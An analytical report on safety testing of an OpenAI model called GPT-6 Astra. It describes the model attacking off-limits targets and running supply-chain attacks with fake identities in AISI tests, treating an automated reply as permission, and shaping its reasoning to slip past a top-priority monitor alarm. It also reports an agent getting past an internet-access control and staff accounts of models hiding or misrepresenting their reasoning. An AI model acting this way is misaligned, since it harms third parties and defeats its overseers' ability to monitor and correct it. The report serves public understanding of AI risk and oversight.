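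One of the two dangers OpenAI had to deal with was that criminals would use Astra to attack people. On prompts designed to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers as further protection, looks for misuse afterwards, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

The other danger was that Astra might do something harmful that nobody had asked for, as the models had in July. OpenAI built a test based on that incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' work. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

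Another system checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it still goes beyond its task. OpenAI believes its normal safeguards, which it had switched off for the July test, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

These safeguards burden legitimate users too. OpenAI warned they might interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review an action and continue, but a task stops if it runs through the interface developers use to build Astra into their own products. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company accepted that the limits would also block some work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws.

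### Reasons to doubt the safeguards

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had judged Astra to be Critical, which obliged the company to spend more on safeguards, and that it had judged the safeguards sufficient, which allowed it to sell the model. It had a much stronger commercial reason to reach the second conclusion, and no outside body had to agree.

Apollo, one of the outside testers, found little misbehaviour in Astra, but 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, included a remark that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the warnings in the system card and said that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

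Astra had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When researchers told models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra did so in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. A model that can control its reasoning this well could in principle hide a plan.

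OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to carry out sabotage secretly. A specialised monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught almost every attempt, but Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alarm in the system OpenAI actually uses. OpenAI points out that this evidence comes mainly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer rules than Sol. That is a fair reason to think Astra rarely tries to evade monitoring, but such evidence becomes less reliable as a model gets better at hiding its reasoning.

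### What the 29.2% figure means

On 28 September AISI published a more worrying result. It had put several models in simulated hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. It then checked whether the models went beyond their task by carrying out a "supply-chain attack", which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

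A pre-release version of Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block this behaviour. Nobody was harmed, because other AI models simulated the internet.

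AISI's result reversed the order of the two models in OpenAI's own test:

| Unrequested attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, with a planted target nearby | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI's test, with outside software projects | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of its test, but Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone without learning to respect limits more generally. A difference in ability may also explain part of the gap, since the AISI figures count completed attacks and Sol may have failed at some it tried. Either way, OpenAI's result of zero poorly predicted Astra's behaviour in a different setting.

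AISI chose a situation likely to provoke the behaviour and removed a layer of protection, so the 29.2% figure is not the rate at which the released product attacks someone. The risk to the public also depends on how often such situations arise and how many attacks the safeguards stop, and AISI measured neither.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers give Astra a million long tasks and 1,000 of them resemble AISI's test. Without safeguards, Astra would complete about 292 attacks. Safeguards would reduce that to about 3 if they stopped 99% of the attacks, or about 29 if they stopped 90%. The number of completed attacks therefore depends more on whether OpenAI's safeguards stop closer to 90% or 99% of them than on whether the rate in AISI's test was 20% or 30%.

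Clear instructions greatly reduce misbehavior. In an earlier version of the results that OpenAI included in the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. That change cut the rate by about 97% and took almost no effort. But it won't protect people if a customer forgets to include the instruction, and a user who wants Astra to attack someone would leave it out.

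The earlier rate was 12%, less than half of the later 29.2%. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later test may have used a different set-up or a different definition of an attack. The card describes the problem, so OpenAI knew about it before the release.

Astra asked for permission before many of its attacks. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply. Businesses that leave agents running overnight may send this kind of reply.

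Astra also often considered whether it was in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But models can mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. In an earlier test with live internet access, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to AISI, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before such incidents.

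### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its result, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

Jain described a trade-off with "laziness". A model that stops at every obstacle rarely exceeds its authority but leaves much of its work undone, while one that keeps trying may bypass a restriction it should respect. GPT-6.1 was better at persisting than earlier models. Training a model to be more useful can therefore make it more dangerous even if it learns no new hacking skills, and the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework are not designed to detect this.

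Jain gave no scores and did not say what result would have been good enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse than the version already on sale, which had the same kind of problem in AISI's test. OpenAI kept selling that version. On 29 September it added information to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI may have had better results for the older model than AISI did. But holding back an unreleased model is also much easier than withdrawing one that customers already use. Holding back GPT-6.1 meant giving up a planned launch in October, and OpenAI could reverse that decision once it had improved the model.

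OpenAI had announced another pause a few days earlier. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a control on internet access. The pause was again a response to an incident and covered far more work than the restrictions of 7 August.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The company told the press that it had added stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and would require an extra security review for users who wanted wider access. These measures address misuse but do not show whether GPT-6.2 stays within its authority better than GPT-6.1 did.

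### What staff were saying in November

In November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their most advanced internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

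They had two main worries: reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat, and some internal models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. One researcher, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

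These reports are weak evidence about any particular model, because the sources were anonymous, the public accounts contain no test results, and worried employees are probably more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Still, staff can see results that outsiders can't, and OpenAI had already published evidence that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The reports should make people somewhat less confident in reassuring test results, especially those that depend on reading a model's reasoning.

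NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes a debate inside the companies about whether to keep the strongest models for internal use or offer them only to selected customers. Either choice would keep criminals from using the models but would offer less protection against a model that acts without permission. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

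### The test that was supposed to last

On 1 December AISI published further evidence that OpenAI had been right to call Astra Critical. AISI had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through it.

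Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models a goal and left them to work out how to reach it. They developed new techniques and built some of their own tools. This is close to OpenAI's second condition for a Critical model, which requires a complete new attack on a hardened target from only a general goal.

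Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The network had automatic protection but no staff responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra can move through a protected network, but much weaker evidence that it could enter one from outside or avoid an alert security team.

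Even with these limits, the August warning now looks much less like a false alarm than Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 did after the laboratory trial. It also came early enough to be useful, since OpenAI restricted Astra almost four months before AISI published this result.

The median cost of a successful run was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2. If open-weight models trail GPT-6 Astra by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download sometime between early January and early April 2027. OpenAI's restrictions would then protect fewer people.

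Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, practise recovering from attacks and disconnect old systems that nobody can repair. Peter Haigh, its deputy technology chief, admitted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that none of this advice was new. Most of it is worth following even if attackers never get a model like Astra, because it also protects against ordinary hackers.
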